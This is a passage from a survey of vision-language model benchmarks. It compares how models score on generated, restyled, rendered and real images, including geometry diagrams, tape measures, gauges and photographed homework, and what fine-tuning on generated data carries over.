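|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 73.8% | 62.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 70.7% | 59.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 67.9% | 55.7% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 54.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.7% | 45.1% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 42.2% | 37.9% | 32.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 38.0% | 35.1% | 25.2% |
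| Phi-3.5-vision | 35.6% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 32.8% | 30.8% | 23.0% |
| Math-LLaVA 13B | 30.1% | 32.0% | 25.9% |

The newest of these models date from April 2025, and there appear to be no published AVSD scores for models released in 2026.

The models rank in nearly the same order on all three sets. Calculated from these scores, ρ is 0.97 between the handcrafted and generated sets and 0.95 between the handcrafted and restyled sets. Part of this agreement arises because the models differ widely in ability, and almost any visual test would put Gemini 2.5 Pro above LLaVA-NeXT.

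One pair of models near the top ranks in the opposite order on generated and handcrafted items. o3 scores 3.3 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on handcrafted items but 8.2 points lower on generated ones. Both sets have more than 5,000 items, so the standard error of such a difference is about 0.9 points, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

The gap between sets also varies by model. On the generated set, both Gemini models score within three points of their handcrafted results, but o1 scores 12 points lower and o3 scores 11 points lower.

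Scores on individual skills differ much more than the totals do. On rotational symmetry, o3 scores 73.5% on handcrafted items and 31.3% on generated ones. On orientation, which means telling clockwise from counterclockwise, it scores 53.7% on handcrafted items and 84.7% on generated ones. The standard error of these differences is at most about 6 points. The two sets evidently test quite different things under the same skill name, so a generated score for one skill is a poor guide to the handcrafted score for that skill. The totals are similar because these differences partly cancel.

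The generated and restyled sets make a cleaner comparison because the same kind of engine composes the figures in both, so they differ mainly in appearance. Every model scored lower on the restyled set, by between 5.6 points (LLaVA-OneVision) and 12.2 points (o3), and the models' ranking barely changed. A few damaged pictures may account for a little of the drop.

### Training on the generated set

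Chae and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT 13B on 360,000 new items from the engine. Its score rose from 31% to 72% on the generated set, from 23% to 55% on the restyled set and from 33% to 45% on the handcrafted set. Fine-tuning on an existing collection of the same size, mostly of complex geometry figures, barely changed its scores.

The model learned something that applies to figures drawn by people, but less than a third of its gain on generated items carried over to them. In the VisOnlyQA experiments, which also compared generated figures with existing ones, about three fifths of the gain carried over.

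The fine-tuned model also makes the generated and handcrafted sets agree less on how the models rank. It scores 72% on the generated set, roughly tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the handcrafted set it is 30 points behind Gemini and would rank seventh of twelve. Adding this one model lowers ρ from 0.97 to about 0.87.

### RealityBench: rendered scenes and real photographs

All of AVSD's images are clean pictures made for the test, so we have to look outside geometry for a comparison with real photographs. *RealityBench*, published in October 2026 by Perrault, Takiar and colleagues at the company Relantic, tested 26 models on 1,378 rendered frames of physical work. The frames show rooftop solar installation and car repair, and the models answered questions such as what a tape measure reads or whether a bolt is in place.

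A 3D graphics program composes each scene, so the ground truth comes from the stored scene data, as in CLEVR. The program also simulates the effects of taking a photo with a phone, including hand shake, poor focus, sensor noise and image compression.

For three of the questions, the team found or took real photographs:

- What does the tape measure read, to within an eighth of an inch? The real set has 133 readings from 84 photos that one of the authors took of monitors, tables and other everyday objects.
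- Which side of the car is in view? The real set has 117 frames.
- Is the damage to the car minor, moderate or severe? The real set has 59 photos, which one author rated.

22 of the models answered both versions. The averages below are computed from their individual scores:

| Question | ρ | Average, rendered | Average, real | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape measure | 0.68 | 11.9% | 17.8% | GLM-5.3 Flash, 4% rendered and 27% real |
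| Side of the car | 0.79 | 81.6% | 82.4% | Grok 4.6, 96% and 84% |
| Severity of damage | 0.63 | 57.5% | 52.5% | GPT-6 Luna, 64% and 36% |

The rendered frames predict roughly which models do well on photographs, and which of the three questions is hardest. They are less useful for picking the best model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came third on rendered tape measures with 30% and first on real ones with 44%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 36% on rendered tape measures and 35% on real ones.

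All of these results are uncertain because the samples are small. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 on the rendered tapes runs from 24% to 48%. The rendered scores for the side of the car differ in steps of about four points, so they must come from about 23 frames. Noise like this tends to lower ρ, so the true agreement may be higher. GLM-5.3 Flash's 27% is also uncertain because 54 of its 133 replies hit the length limit and the team excluded them.

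The photographs don't match the renders exactly either. The rendered tapes stand between a roof and a solar panel, while the real ones measure furniture. Some of the differences in score may come from the change of scene rather than from rendering.

One weakness the team found would also matter for geometry. When a tape stood upright on the roof, the models labeled it tilted 75% of the time. They seemed to measure its angle relative to the edges of the picture instead of the solar panel.

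### Gauges and rulers

Reading a dial or ruler is closer to reading a diagram. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested 18 models on 1,272 real images of measuring instruments and 1,170 generated ones. A program drew some of the generated images as flat pictures and rendered others in 3D.

Every model scored lower on the generated images than on the real ones, by 0.1 to 4.1 points, and the models' overall scores on the two sets correlate at ρ = 0.92. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 30.2% on real images and 26.3% on generated ones. As with AVSD's skills, the overall scores agree more closely than the scores for individual categories. Gemini scored 31.5% on real dials and 18.3% on generated ones, but 21.9% on real straight scales, such as rulers, and 40.0% on generated ones.

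Training on generated instruments greatly improved the scores on generated images and helped less on real ones.

The size of the gap also depends on the image generator, so a gap measured for one can't be assumed for the next. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge that uses AI-generated pictures, compared them with real ones for 100 facts. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B scored 78% on the real pictures, 55% on pictures from an older generator and 76% on pictures from its successor.

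### What generated diagrams leave out

The engines in the earlier sections draw sharp lines on a clean background, and the question comes as typed text. Many figures people want models to read look different.

**Photographed pages.** The best evidence comes from *MathReal* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,000 school maths questions that users had photographed with their phones. Many are on plane and solid geometry. The team also found clean versions of the images for 175 of the questions, and most models did clearly better on these. Llama 4 Maverick gained 12.0 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning gained 11.8.

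Rotated photos cut the share of fully correct answers by about 25 percentage points for Claude and 20 for ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1.6, but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Because the losses differ so much between models, a test on clean images can rank them incorrectly for photographed homework.

Some of the difficulty in *MathReal* comes from reading the question's text, which is also part of the photo. Grok 4 scored 5.4% from the photo alone and 57.7% when it also received the question as typed text.

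*DrawEduMath* (Baral, Lucy and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,030 images of students' handwritten maths work, with questions and answers written by teachers. Even the best models of the time had much room for improvement. The dataset has no clean copies of the drawings, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the handwriting. AVSD's restyled set doesn't show this either, because even a figure on a painted blackboard still follows the exact edges that the engine drew.

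*Math Blind* (2025) tested nine models on the plane figures of MathGLANCE. The more shapes a figure contained, the worse the models located, named and counted them. Adding visual distractors lowered most models' scores by 2 to 10 points, even when the prompt told the models to ignore them. VisOnlyQA also tested extra lines, but its models scored too close to chance to show any such effect.

Moderate image noise lowered most models' scores and raised a few. The team suspects that the models that improved had seen many degraded images in training.

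When an engine draws a figure from the same coordinates it uses to compute the answer, the figure is always to scale. Exam authors often draw figures that aren't, and print a warning next to them. A model that estimates an angle from how it looks, as Kazemi and colleagues suspected PaLI of doing on GeomVerse, could therefore gain points on generated figures and lose them on exam figures. There appear to be no published measurements of this effect. Researchers could easily test for it by having an engine draw a figure from one set of numbers and label it with another.

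A textbook author usually builds a figure around one idea that the student should notice. An engine that combines shapes at random doesn't do this, and it may add steps that don't matter, like the shifted triangle in GeoSym. GeomVerse's tree of shapes also rules out many standard school figures. It's hard to measure how much these limitations matter, because the figures in generated problems also usually look different from those in textbooks.

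Developers can add some of the missing features to their engines. *Toward an Artificial General Teacher* (2026) describes an engine for training models to find named parts of a geometry diagram. The lines in these diagrams are often only one to three pixels wide. The engine renders a fifth of its diagrams at low resolution to make them look jagged, which greatly improved results on low-resolution test images without harming results on sharp ones. *GeoDANO* (2025) adapts the model instead. It first trains a vision encoder to recognise geometric facts in diagrams, then uses a few examples of each new drawing style to extend that ability to real-world diagrams. The adapted model beat general and specialised VLMs on MathVerse's plane geometry problems, which come in several drawing styles.
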